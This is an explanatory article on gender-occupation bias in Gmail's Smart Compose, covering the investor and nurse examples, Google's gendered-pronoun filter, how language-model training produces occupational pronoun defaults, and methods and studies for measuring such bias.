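# Gender-occupation bias in neural phrase suggestions and the filtering of gendered pronouns

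## Phrase suggestions in email and the investor and nurse examples

A phrase suggestion is a short continuation of a message that a program predicts and displays as a person types. Gmail has offered phrase suggestions since 2018 through a feature called Smart Compose. The program behind Smart Compose learned to predict words from billions of emails, and it picked up some patterns that Google did not want it to repeat, including gender-occupation bias, a tendency to predict a person's gender when the text gives only their occupation. In Google's tests, Smart Compose's models continued a sentence about meeting an investor with "him" and the same sentence about a nurse with "her". Google responded with a pronoun filter, which withholds any suggestion containing a gendered pronoun.

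### How a phrase suggestion works

Smart Compose uses a language model, a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019), the developers' own account of the system, describes an English model that works with whole words and has a vocabulary of the 50,000 most frequent ones.

The text that the user has already typed is the prefix. The model computes a probability for each word that might come after it. The program then adds a likely word, runs the model again on the longer text, and builds up a phrase in this way. The probability of a whole phrase is the product of the probabilities of its words, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

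P(w₁ … wₙ | prefix) = P(w₁ | prefix) × P(w₂ | prefix, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prefix, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A suggestion is a predicted continuation that the system shows on the screen. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the user has typed "Look f" and the system offers the rest of "Look forward to seeing you". When Google announced the feature, Lambert (2018) explained in *SUBJECT: Write emails faster with Smart Compose in Gmail* that the user accepts a suggestion with the Tab key. The user can also ignore it and keep typing.

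Wu (2018) explains in *Smart Compose*, a technical post from the same month, that the model receives the subject line and, in a reply, the previous email, as well as the prefix. This context changes the suggestions considerably. Typing only "Y" leads to "You're welcome" after an email that reads "Thank you!" and to "Yes please" after one that reads "Do you want tea?"

Training adjusts the model to give the highest possible probability to the words people wrote in a collection of about eight billion English messages. It does not check predictions against the facts of each case. If the model has no information about a particular investor, it still assigns probabilities to "him" and "her" based on the surrounding words and what people wrote about other investors.

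Gmail also has an older and simpler kind of help, the one-tap reply. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that reads an incoming message and offers a few complete answers, such as "I can do Tuesday" or "How about Wednesday?" It chooses them once per message from a set that Google prepared in advance, whereas Smart Compose works on nearly every keystroke and puts its phrases together as the user types. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a study of email replies on mobile phones, describes sentence completions as supporting manual writing and ready-made replies as replacing it. Developers can search a prepared list of replies and delete every "him" before anyone uses the product. Smart Compose's phrases don't exist until somebody types, so filtering their pronouns requires a rule that operates while the system is running.

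The row of suggested words above a phone keyboard is more similar to Smart Compose, since it too predicts from what the user has just typed. In Gboard, Google's keyboard, the row has three places. According to *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018), the most probable candidate goes in the centre and the next two on either side, so typing "I love you" brings up "and", "too" and "so much". This row can show both "him" and "her", whereas Smart Compose shows one continuation, and only when its score is high enough, so the writer would see only the more probable pronoun.

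These boundaries have since become less clear. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) lists both next-word prediction and smart compose among the functions that small language models perform in Gboard, and Apple's *How to use Auto-Correction and predictive text on your iPhone* describes a keyboard that offers phrases as well as words. Gmail now also has a "Help me write" tool that drafts a whole email from a prompt. In *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users*, Sood (2026) reported in November 2026 that Google was extending the tool to many more workplace and school accounts. Smart Compose remains available, and Google's help page for it, *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*, lists five languages and includes a caution that language models "can also reflect human cognitive biases".

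### The investor and the nurse

Chen and colleagues illustrate that caution with two sentences. When the email contained "I am meeting an investor next week", their models suggested "Did you want to meet him". When "a nurse" replaced "an investor", the suggestion ended in "her".

Either sentence alone would be weak evidence of occupational bias. With only the investor sentence, Google could not have ruled out that the model suggested "him" after "want to meet" whatever came earlier in the email, because "him" was more common in that position in the training text. Such a model would also suggest "him" after a sentence about a nurse, so its bias would not involve occupations. Similarly, if Google had tested only the nurse sentence, a general preference for "her" would explain the result equally well.

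Taken together, the two sentences exclude both explanations. A model with a fixed preference for one pronoun cannot switch to the other. Apart from the article, which has to change from "an" to "a", the occupation is the only difference between the two prefixes, so the occupation must account for the change of pronoun. In terms of the model's probabilities, and with the rest of the text held constant, the pair implies:

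P(him | investor) > P(her | investor)

P(her | nurse) > P(him | nurse)

The model's default pronoun is the one it gives the highest probability when nothing else in the text indicates gender. It is "him" for an investor and "her" for a nurse.

The two examples do not show how large the effect is. Because the screen shows only the winning phrase, a model that ranked "him" first by 51 to 49 would look the same as one that ranked it first by 99 to 1. Chen and colleagues write that they found "instances" of gender-occupation bias, but they do not report how many occupations they tried or how often the pronoun followed the stereotype. Two occupations with strong and opposite gender associations illustrate the bias clearly, but they are a poor basis for estimating what the same models would have suggested for an accountant or a pharmacist.

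### Discovery, launch and disclosure

The investor example became public before the nurse example, in a Reuters report of 27 November 2018. In *Fearful of bias, Google blocks gender-based pronouns from new AI tool*, Dave (2018) wrote that a Google research scientist had discovered the problem that January. The scientist typed the sentence about the investor, and Smart Compose suggested "Do you want to meet him?" Dave's source was Paul Lambert, the Gmail product manager who had also written the launch announcement.

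Google released the feature between the discovery and the Reuters report. Lambert announced it on 8 May 2018 without mentioning pronouns. In a technical post eight days later, Wu acknowledged that language models can produce unwanted associations between words and said that Google was researching ways to reduce them, but did not mention the filter either. In September, Google extended Smart Compose to G Suite, its package for organisations, and Google's *Smart Compose in Gmail now available for G Suite* (2018) told administrators that it would be on by default. The feature had therefore been in use for about six months before the public learned that it never offered "him" or "her".

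The nurse example first appeared in a paper that Chen and colleagues published at a data-mining conference in August 2019. They do not date the nurse test. Their investor suggestion begins with "Did", while Lambert's begins with "Do", so the investor and nurse examples may come from a later run of the same experiment, or one of the two quotations may be inexact.

Retellings of the story often contain one of two mistakes. The first is crediting Lambert with the discovery, which he reported but did not make. Ubergizmo (2018), a technology site, wrote that the example came to light "when he typed" the sentence, where "he" could only refer to Lambert. In Dave's report, the same words refer to the research scientist, whom Dave does not name. KPBS's *Google Tweaks Email Program That Assumed An Investor Was Male* (2018), a story from the American broadcaster NPR, correctly credits the scientist.

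The other mistake is to treat the filter as a response to something Gmail users had seen. In *Google removes pronouns from Gmail 'smart compose' feature*, Griffin (2018) told readers of The Independent that the feature "will no longer" help them with gendered pronouns. Readers could get this impression from Dave's Reuters report, which described the ban as a "new policy". But a Google spokesperson told the news site Mashable that the company noticed the bias in January 2018 and took measures against it before the launch in May. This is Google's own account, and neither of its posts from May 2018 confirms it, but it is consistent with Dave's report, including the January date.

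If Google's account is right, the investor suggestion appeared only in internal testing, never in the public version of Smart Compose. The word "new" better describes the change to Smart Reply, which had been in Gmail since 2017. Dave reported that the ban also changed that feature's list of possible responses. The wording of the 2019 paper has probably added to the confusion. Chen and colleagues say that they found the bias "when testing our models", but then introduce the example with "when a user was composing an e-mail". *Who Wrote this?* (2022), a paper on automated replies in the workplace, describes the testers as "users of a predictive writing app".

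### A wrong guess, a stereotyped pattern and an influence on writers

The example mixes three problems, and the public discussion in 2018 moved between them without much notice.

Google's product leaders talked mostly about wrong guesses. According to Dave, they thought the risk was too high that Smart Compose would predict someone's sex or gender identity incorrectly and offend users. Lambert said gender was "a big, big thing" to get wrong. Referring to someone with the wrong pronoun is called misgendering. If the investor is a man who uses "he", the suggestion "him" is correct, however the model arrived at it. The writer usually knows which pronoun is right and can ignore a wrong suggestion, but the suggestion may still offend, or a hurried writer may accept it and send it.

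A first name would often help the model avoid such errors, but Google replaced personal names, phone numbers and web addresses in the training emails with special tokens. The model therefore had little opportunity to learn which names tend to go with which pronouns.

Chen and colleagues used "gender-occupation bias" to describe a pattern across many predictions. Their claim can be true without a real investor or nurse, and the pattern can be present even when every guess happens to be right. A prediction is pro-stereotypical if it matches the gender that people commonly associate with the occupation, as "her" does for a nurse, and anti-stereotypical if it goes against that association.

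A small calculation shows how far the pattern and the errors can come apart. Imagine an occupation in which 90 percent of the workers are women who use "she" and 10 percent are men who use "he", and a model that knows nothing about the individual:

| How the model chooses a pronoun | Share of workers it misgenders |
|---|---|
| Always "her" | 10% |
| "Her" nine times in ten, at random | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% |
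| "Her" or "him" with equal chance | 50% |

The model that always predicts "her" misgenders the fewest people but has the most rigid pattern. The coin toss avoids that pattern but misgenders half of the people concerned. As long as the system has to pick between "him" and "her" without knowing which is right, reducing one problem makes the other worse. This partly explains the appeal of a filter that suggests neither, even though some suggestions are lost.

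People can also disagree about when a pattern is objectionable. Calvin Lai, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Mashable that the predictions depend on how people use language, which sometimes reflects the world accurately and sometimes does not. A model could match the actual shares of women and men in an occupation or exaggerate the difference between them, and the investor and nurse sentences don't show which it did.

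The third problem is how the suggestions affect people who see them while writing. Toni Van Pelt, then president of the National Organization for Women, an American advocacy group, told Mashable that a woman who sees a system refer to an engineer as "him" may conclude that only men make good engineers. This is a claim about human psychology, so inspecting the model's probabilities cannot confirm it. Writers might ignore the pronouns, and then even a heavily stereotyped model would have little influence on them. They might also be affected by suggestions that were always correct, if those suggestions kept presenting investors as men.

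Scale is the main reason to take the possibility seriously. Lambert told Reuters that Gmail had 1.5 billion users and that Smart Compose assisted on 11 percent of the messages sent from Gmail.com. A default pronoun in a shared model would appear in the drafts of many people who had not themselves assumed that investors are men. To find out whether it changes what they write, researchers have to show writers suggestions and compare the resulting texts. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of writing with predictive text, set out to collect this kind of evidence.

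## How a language model comes to link an occupation with a pronoun

Smart Compose's model learned its default pronouns from the same training that taught it to finish "Look forward to seeing you", not from rules engineers wrote about investors or nurses. The model was trained to predict the words in people's emails, and an occupation mentioned earlier in a message made some pronouns easier to predict.

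### What training rewards

A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The versions that Google tried out for Smart Compose had between about 78 million and 507 million of them. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, described an early neural-network method for setting such numbers, and Chen and colleagues give essentially the same objective for Smart Compose. Training looks for the parameters θ that make the log probability of what people actually wrote as high as possible:

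L(θ) = Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁; θ)

The training program goes through the text word by word. At each position, it computes the probability P that the model assigned to the actual next word, then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise P. The penalty is −log P, which grows without limit as P approaches zero, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily.

A small invented corpus shows how this turns counts into probabilities. Suppose it consists of twenty messages, each of which reads "I spoke to the investor and thanked" or "I spoke to the nurse and thanked", followed by a pronoun:

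| Occupation | Messages with "him" | Messages with "her" |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | 7 | 3 |
| Nurse | 2 | 8 |

Let p be the probability that the model gives to "her" after the nurse sentence, which leaves 1 − p for "him". The ten nurse messages then contribute 8 log p + 2 log(1 − p) to the objective. In natural logarithms, this comes to −6.93 if p is 0.5, −5.00 if p is 0.8 and −9.29 if p is 0.99. The maximum lies where the derivative is zero:

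8/p − 2/(1 − p) = 0, so p = 0.8

That equals the share of "her" in the nurse messages. By the same reasoning, the best value for P(him | investor) is 0.7. The objective does not favour exaggeration. A model that gives "her" a probability of 0.99 scores worse than one that gives each pronoun 0.5, because two of the ten nurse messages contain "him".

The training objective favours using the occupation. A model that ignored it would have to give "her" the same probability in all twenty messages. The best such probability is the overall share, 11/20, which gives a total score of −13.76. The model with separate probabilities for nurses and investors scores higher, at −11.11. Training therefore moves a model towards using the occupation whenever the occupation carries information about the pronoun, and the objective contains no term for whether that use is fair.

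For their main test of quality, Chen and colleagues at Google held back 20 percent of the messages and compared models by log perplexity, which improves as a model gives more probability to the words people wrote. A model that defaults to a particular pronoun for an occupation would normally do a little better on this test than one that doesn't.

The counts are also counts of messages, not of people. All eight "her" messages could be about one nurse with many grateful correspondents.

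### From counts to word vectors

Older language models stored such counts in a table. Bengio and colleagues explain that these models typically used sequences of three words, predicting each word from the two before it. A table of that kind could not link "investor" to "him" in Google's example, because seven words separate them and the prediction would depend only on "to meet". Using longer sequences creates another problem, because most of them never occur in the training text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a full table for sequences of ten words would need about 10⁵⁰ entries.

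Bengio and colleagues solved this by giving each word a vector, a list of numbers that the training program adjusts along with the rest of the model. Words that play similar roles in the text end up with similar vectors. Since the model computes its predictions from the vectors by a smooth function, similar vectors lead to similar predictions. In their example, training a model on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" raises the probability it gives to a sentence about a dog running in a room, even if no one has written it. Their vectors had between 30 and 100 numbers each, while some of the Smart Compose models used 256.

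A model can extend a pronoun association from one occupation to another in the same way. Suppose the invented corpus grew to include messages about midwives, none of which contained "him" or "her". If those messages mentioned wards, patients and night shifts, as the nurse messages did, "midwife" would get a vector close to that of "nurse", and the model would tend to predict "her" for midwives too. Deleting one offending sentence from the training text would have little effect, because thousands of similar sentences support the same prediction.

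Researchers had shown that word vectors carry occupational stereotypes before Gmail had Smart Compose. The best-known demonstration is *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published in *Science* in 2017. They tested GloVe, a widely used set of vectors that others had computed from 840 billion tokens of web text. For each of 50 occupations, including nurse, they measured whether its vector lay closer to those of eight female words, such as "she", "her" and "daughter", or to those of eight male words. The results had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015.

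In a draft of the same paper, Caliskan and colleagues repeated the tests with vectors trained on Google News and got a similar result. The occupations' gender scores in the two sets of vectors had a correlation of 0.88. The result does vary with the occupations, the country and the text. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) compared the gender associations of 62 occupations with official British statistics and found a correlation of only 0.57. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) used vectors for successive decades and found that the gender association of occupations followed women's changing share of the jobs.

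A correlation of 0.90 means that the vectors rank occupations from most male to most female in nearly the same order as the labour statistics. It doesn't show whether the overall level is right, because the correlation would still be 0.90 if every occupation's score moved the same distance towards "male". Caliskan and colleagues also write that word vectors "amplify" the signal in raw word counts, meaning that compressing the counts into a few hundred numbers makes the pattern easier to detect. This is different from a model making women rarer in a job than they are in its training text.

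### What Google removed from the emails

Smart Compose's training text was unusual in having special tokens in place of personal names, which is relevant to pronouns. Google's software also deleted quoted and forwarded messages, greetings such as "Hi John" and closings such as "Best regards, Mary".

These steps protect privacy, since a model cannot reproduce names that were removed from its data. They probably also made the model rely more on occupations to predict pronouns. In the message "Maria, our new investor, arrives on Monday. Can you meet her?", the name makes "her" easy to predict. Once a marker that could stand for any name replaces "Maria", the most informative word left is "investor".

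Caliskan and colleagues tested 50 first names that both women and men use, such as Taylor and Leslie, and found a correlation of 0.84 between the gender association of a name's vector and the percentage of women among people with that name. Text must reveal even more about less ambiguous names, such as Maria. The greetings and closings matter less because they usually identify the recipient and the sender, who appear in the message as "you" and "I" rather than "him" or "her". Only a comparison of models trained with and without names could show how much the names affected pronouns.

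Chen and colleagues also had to build the system without anyone on the project looking at the emails. People outside Google cannot look at them either, so they cannot check how often Gmail users wrote "him" about an investor. To compare a model's pronouns with those in its training text, researchers need a model whose training text is public.

### The workforce, the text and the model

Three different skews can attach to the same occupation, and discussions of bias often run them together.

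| Skew | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Workforce | The share of women and men among people who do the job (the labour-force baseline) |
| Text | How often female and male words appear near the job title in the training text |
| Model | How often the model uses female and male words for a person with that job |

The text can depart from the workforce because people do not write about all workers equally often. The model can depart from both.

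*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compares the gender associations of 220 occupations in a language model's training text, in its output and in the US workforce. The researchers used OLMo 7B, whose makers released both the model and its training data, a collection of about three trillion tokens called Dolma. For each occupation, they sampled 100,000 documents that mentioned it and counted the female and male words in the same sentences as the job title. They then gave the model openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]" and collected 50 continuations for each combination of occupation, opening and sampling method. The workforce figures came from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

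Women were scarcer in Dolma's text than in the workforce. Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8 percent. The occupations still followed a familiar order, with personal care towards the female end and construction towards the male end. A correlation like the one in Caliskan and colleagues would not reveal the overall shortage of women.

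Thaler and colleagues conclude that the model amplified the bias of its training data. In farming, fishing and forestry, the share of female continuations was 15.7 percentage points lower than the female share in the training text, and among healthcare practitioners it was 12.6 points lower. Cleaning was the exception, with women 2.7 points more common in the model's output than in the text.

The invented corpus gives no reason to expect this, because the objective in that example was highest when the model matched the text exactly. One possible cause is the way a program picks words from the model's probabilities. If it always picked the most likely word, an 80 percent probability of "her" would produce "her" 100 percent of the time. But the pattern also held when Thaler and colleagues sampled words in proportion to their probabilities, and sampling method and opening together explained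 less than 3 percent of the variation.

Part of the gap may come from differences in how the training text and the model's output were counted. In the text, a sentence such as "The nurse told him to wait" adds a male word to the count for nurses, although "him" refers to somebody else. Sentences that mention both women and men add to both sides and pull the count towards an even split. Thaler and colleagues excluded such mixed cases from the model's count by discarding every continuation that contained both female and male words. A model that reproduced its training text perfectly could therefore look somewhat more skewed than the text. The evidence that OLMo 7B inherited the skew in its training text is stronger than the evidence for how much it added to that skew.

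The direction of the bias is not fixed. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked OLMo 3, a newer model from the same family, to write stories about people with a given occupation and level of education. Before any post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant), the model made a higher share of the characters women than in the labour-force baseline for nearly all of 84 occupations. Post-training raised the odds of a female character further.

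The difference from OLMo 7B may come partly from the method. Gadhia and colleagues prompted the version not trained for chat with a first-person description and used another language model to decide the character's gender, while Thaler and colleagues counted words in continuations about "the nurse" or "the farmer". Even so, one cannot safely infer a model's default pronouns from workforce statistics or assume that every model underrepresents women.

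### Default pronouns inside the network

Comparing text with output doesn't show the computation in between. In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) noted that many earlier attempts to examine this computation could show that a network contained information about gender, but not that the network used it to make predictions. Mediation analysis tests whether the information is used by changing an intermediate part of the computation and measuring how much the output changes. Vig and colleagues found that the effects of gender bias were concentrated in specific components of the model.

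In June 2026, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, applied a related method to a harder case, in which an occupational default competes with pronouns already in the text. In their test, one sentence introduces a technician and refers to that person as "they". The next mentions a customer and uses "she". A final sentence returns to the technician and leaves a blank for the pronoun. Three mechanisms would fill it differently:

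- Binding retrieves the pronoun that the text gave the technician, which is "they" and the right answer.
- Recency repeats the last pronoun in the text, "she".
- Stereotype supplies the model's default pronoun for technicians, which in most of the models is "he".

Google's investor email is a simpler case. It contains no earlier "he", "she" or "they", so neither binding nor recency can counteract the occupational default.

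To test whether a network contains these mechanisms, Trinley and colleagues swapped parts of its internal state between texts. They ran the model on a source text and recorded the numbers at one layer, a stage in the network's sequence of computations. Then they ran it on a base text and replaced some of the numbers at that layer with those from the source text. If the replaced part carries the stereotype, the model's answer should change to the default pronoun for the source text's occupation. They used a search procedure to find which directions in the layer to swap, and scored how often the answer changed as predicted.

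They ran this search in six models and found a part that worked for each mechanism in every model. For the stereotype, the best scores ranged from 0.60 in the smallest model, OLMo-2-1B, to 0.90 in Gemma-2-9B. Changing such a part is therefore enough to change the pronoun. But because the researchers trained the search to produce that change, the result alone does not show how heavily the model relies on the part when nobody alters it.

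The study found no common location for default pronouns. The best layer for the stereotype was layer 7 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 8 in Llama-3.1-8B. For OLMo-2-7B, the paper's text gives layer 0 but one of its tables gives layer 14, so the exact positions deserve little weight.

Directions the search learned for binding often worked about as well for the stereotype, and vice versa, but recency behaved differently. Trinley and colleagues explain this with two copying routes. One retrieves an occupation and its pronoun as a unit, whether the pairing comes from the current text or from training, and the other repeats a recent word.

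They tested the routes by switching off attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. In OLMo-2-1B, switching off the 11 heads most involved in retrieving the occupation's pronoun cut accuracy from 94 to 16 percent, while switching off 11 random heads lowered it by only 7 points. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off a single head that copied recent pronouns raised accuracy from 46 to 90 percent, which suggests this head had been overriding the right answer. These tests used 50 examples each, and Llama-3.1-8B did not fit the pattern for retrieval. The tests also used pronouns stated in the text, so the evidence that stereotypes take the same route comes mainly from the overlap in the earlier experiment.

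If a network uses the same mechanism to link pronouns to occupations and to individual people, weakening its occupational stereotypes could also damage its ability to keep using "they" for a particular technician who uses that pronoun.

Trinley and colleagues also fitted a simple formula that adds up a contribution from each mechanism to predict the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". Across ten models, the similarity between its predictions and the models' behaviour was between 0.915 and 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. They describe this as explaining 91 to 99.5 percent of behaviour, but that overstates what a similarity score shows, since the formula still reached between 0.70 and 0.98 with binding alone. Comparing versions of the formula is more useful. Leaving out binding made little difference and sometimes improved the fit, while leaving out both recency and stereotype usually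 worsened it most, lowering the score in Qwen2.5-7B from 0.915 to 0.700.

To know which pronoun counted as the stereotype, the researchers first had to establish each model's defaults. They gave ten models sentences about some 60 occupations with no earlier pronoun and recorded whether "he", "she" or "they" was most probable. The list includes nurses but not investors. A selection from their results shows how much the defaults vary:

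| Occupation | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | OLMo-2-1B | OLMo-2-7B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | she | she | he | she | she |
| Librarian | she | she | he | she | she |
| Accountant | he | they | he | she | he |
| Engineer | he | they | he | she | he |
| Plumber | he | they | he | he | he |

Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B repeat the pattern that Google found in 2018. Llama-3.1-70B mostly produces "they" in place of "he" but still produces "she" for nurses and librarians, so the occupation still affects the pronoun. OLMo-2-1B produces "he" for both nurses and plumbers, so it would not produce the contrast between Google's two sentences. OLMo-2-7B produces "she" for nearly every occupation except a few trades such as plumber and electrician.

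OLMo-2-1B might still assign "she" a higher probability for a nurse than for a plumber, since the table records only the top pronoun for each occupation. The researchers also tested post-trained models using a multiple-choice question, so the same models might behave differently when completing an email.

A model's default pronoun also does not predict which mistakes it will make once the text contains other pronouns. OLMo-2-7B usually defaults to "she", but when the text gave a worker's pronoun and then mentioned another person with a different one, the model correctly kept "he" for the worker 98.8 percent of the time, "she" 33.3 percent and "they" 4.9 percent.

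## Measuring the bias, and what current models show

A list of default pronouns shows which pronoun a model ranks first for each occupation, but not how far ahead it is. To compare two models, or one model before and after further training, researchers need a score for each occupation. They also have to decide what score an unbiased model would get, and that choice can reverse their conclusion about a model.

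### The log-odds score

The basic score for an occupation is the difference between two log probabilities:

s = log P(he | occupation context) − log P(she | occupation context)

The context is a piece of text that mentions the occupation and contains no other clue to gender. Suppose a model reads "The accountant said that" and gives "he" a probability of 0.12 and "she" a probability of 0.04. The remaining 0.84 goes to other words, such as "the" and "they". In natural logarithms:

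s = log 0.12 − log 0.04 = log 3 ≈ 1.10

A positive score means that the model leans towards "he", a negative score means that it leans towards "she", and zero means that the two are equally likely. The score is 1.10 when "he" is three times as likely as "she" and −1.10 when the reverse is true, so equally strong leanings get scores of equal size.

The score measures how strongly a model prefers one pronoun over another, which Google's investor and nurse sentences could not. A model that prefers "him" by 51 to 49 scores 0.04, and one that prefers it by 99 to 1 scores 4.60.

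Comparing two occupations' scores also separates the effect of occupation from a model's general tendency to favor one pronoun. In the invented corpus of messages about investors and nurses, the best-fitting model's score for "him" versus "her" is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 for investors and log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 for nurses, a gap of 2.23. If a general shift toward "him" raised both scores by one, the gap would still be 2.23.

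Anyone who can run a model can calculate the score from a single pass over the sentence. As Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) set out in *The Confidence Trap*, the model first computes a raw number z for every word in its vocabulary and then turns these numbers into probabilities:

P(w | context) = exp(z_w) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

The denominator is the same for both pronouns, so it cancels, and s is z_he − z_she. If a company does not reveal its model's probabilities, researchers can ask the model the same question many times and count the answers.

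One weakness is that the formula leaves out "they". A model that gives "they" a probability of 0.90, "he" 0.09 and "she" 0.01 scores log 9, or 2.20. A model that gives "he" 0.90 and "she" 0.10 gets the same score, although the first model would nearly always write "they".

### Equal probability or the workforce

One common reference point is equal probability, which makes zero the unbiased score. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) use it in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, reasoning that a model with no information about a person's gender should produce masculine and feminine pronouns equally often. The other reference point is the labour-force baseline, which makes the unbiased score the log of the ratio of men to women in the occupation.

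About 92 percent of hairdressers in the United States are women, so their labour-force baseline is log(0.08/0.92) = −2.44. Four imaginary models show how much the choice of standard matters:

| Share of "she" among "he" and "she" | Score | Against equal probability | Against the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | No bias | 2.44 towards men |
| 75% | −1.10 | 1.10 towards women | 1.34 towards men |
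| 92% | −2.44 | 2.44 towards women | No bias |
| 98% | −3.89 | 3.89 towards women | 1.45 towards women |

The model that writes "she" 75 percent of the time favours women by one standard and men by the other. Both descriptions are accurate.

Researchers who use labour statistics mostly avoid treating them as a target. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) call them a descriptive baseline and warn that matching them can make existing inequities look natural. The baseline is also inexact, because job titles rarely match statistical categories. In their study of OLMo 3, Gadhia and colleagues had to use the category "managers, all other" for entrepreneurs and a category covering everyone in education, training and libraries for teachers. Giving each gender equal probability avoids these problems, but it is equivalent to a coin toss, which misgenders half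 the people concerned.

Some studies make a third comparison, with what people believe about an occupation. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek et al., 2023) found that four models were three to six times as likely to choose an occupation that fitted the stereotype for a person's gender as one that did not. The models' choices were closer to people's perceptions than to official job statistics, but more biased than either.

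### Templates, sentence pairs and stories

The simplest test is a fill-in template, a fixed sentence with a slot for the occupation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper by Brown, Mann and colleagues that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, used prompts such as "The detective was a". It reported that a male word was more likely than a female one to follow for 83 percent of 388 occupations. That result is out of date, since it describes a model with no post-training, and many newer models favor female words when they write stories.

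Winogender and WinoBias, two collections of sentences from 2018, test the more demanding task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Winogender has 720 sentences, each with an occupation and another participant. In "The paramedic helped the passenger because she was injured", the injured person is the passenger, whether the pronoun is "she" or "he". WinoBias has 3,160 sentences, each with two occupations, such as "The developer argued with the designer and slapped her in the face". Here the grammar shows that "her" refers to the designer. A system that follows the grammar gets the sentence right with either pronoun, but one that relies on stereotypes does worse when the pronoun goes against the stereotype.

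Smart Compose has to predict pronouns, which is a different task from interpreting a pronoun already in the text. Researchers can bring the two tasks closer by deleting the pronoun and having the model fill the gap. A model that predicts from left to right cannot use the words after the gap, so some newer collections put the pronoun at the end of the sentence. One of them, GenderLex, contains sentences such as "The lawyer stated that the legal case was won by him".

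Public tests also become less reliable over time, because a model that has seen the test sentences in training may behave differently on them than on ordinary text. Kotek and Dockum wrote new sentences because they thought WinoBias was probably in the models' training data.

Asking models to write stories avoids the need for fixed sentences. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked models for a story opening and setting, "including the full name of the main character", who had a given occupation. Nothing in the request hints at a test of gender. The scoring is more difficult, because researchers have to determine the character's gender from the text. Pronouns were unreliable, since they may refer to other characters and some stories are in the first person. The researchers instead used a program to classify the first name, and its results agreed with their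 own reading in 98.77 percent of 3,000 stories.

### Three pronoun tests from 2026

Sabir and colleagues asked whether a model's confidence in a pronoun is justified. Answering that requires a correct pronoun to compare against, but "The surgeon called the nurse and instructed her to prepare for surgery" doesn't have one, since the nurse could equally be "him". They therefore had people label the more stereotypical version of each sentence, and counted a model's choice as correct if it matched that version.

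Their main measure, expected calibration error, sorts the predictions into groups Bₘ of similar confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

If a model assigns 80 percent probability to the pronoun it rates most likely in each of 100 sentences, and that pronoun matches the label in 60 of them, the error is 0.20.

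Among six open models, Gemma-2-9B had the largest error on all three collections of sentences, from 0.327 on GenderLex to 0.429 on WinoBias. GPT-J-6B, an older model, had the smallest error on GenderLex, at 0.076. On WinoBias, Gemma's choices matched the human labels only 50.9 percent of the time. Its error was 0.067 for sentences that people associated with men and 0.895 for those they associated with women, as one would expect if the model confidently chose the male pronoun almost everywhere. That would be a fixed preference for one pronoun, which Google's nurse sentence had ruled out as the explanation for Smart Compose.

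A low calibration error does not show that a model is fair. In the study's correction experiment, the researchers adjusted the models' probabilities using about half of the WinoBias sentences and tested them on the rest. The calibration error fell to about a third of its original value, so the models' confidence became a more reliable guide to human stereotypes. But their choices also became more stereotyped. In Qwen2.5-7B, agreement with the stereotype labels rose from 61.1 to 76.4 percent. Sabir and colleagues state that such corrections do not reduce bias.

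Kumar and colleagues tested whether a pronoun score stays the same after a small change in the surrounding text. They had five open models choose between a masculine and a feminine pronoun in 360 templates adapted from Winogender. One template reads "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair". In some runs, they added a sentence before it about the same mechanic and customer, with a pronoun that showed the customer's gender. The customer's gender gives no information about the mechanic's, so it should not affect the answer.

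The extra sentence affected the answer in every model. Without it, the choices of four of the five models correlated with people's ratings of how feminine each role is. Adding it weakened the correlations and mostly eliminated them, and in most of the models the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the mechanic's. Unrelated sentences without pronouns had a smaller effect. Even without any added context, the order of the two options generally carried more information about a model's choice than the stereotype did.

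Repetition of the last pronoun, the recency mechanism that Trinley and colleagues had described, could explain part of this. To look for something beyond it, Kumar and colleagues tested whether each model could be described as having fixed pronoun probabilities that the extra sentence merely raises or lowers. The share of template pairs that didn't fit this description ranged from 19 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B to 52 percent in Phi-4. In those cases, an occupation's score without context can't simply be corrected for context, because the effect depends on the particular sentence that came before.

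These models were fairly small, and a forced choice between two words is an artificial task. Still, emails are full of pronouns that refer to other people, so a stereotype that dominates in an isolated sentence may matter much less in a real message, and an irrelevant "she" may matter more.

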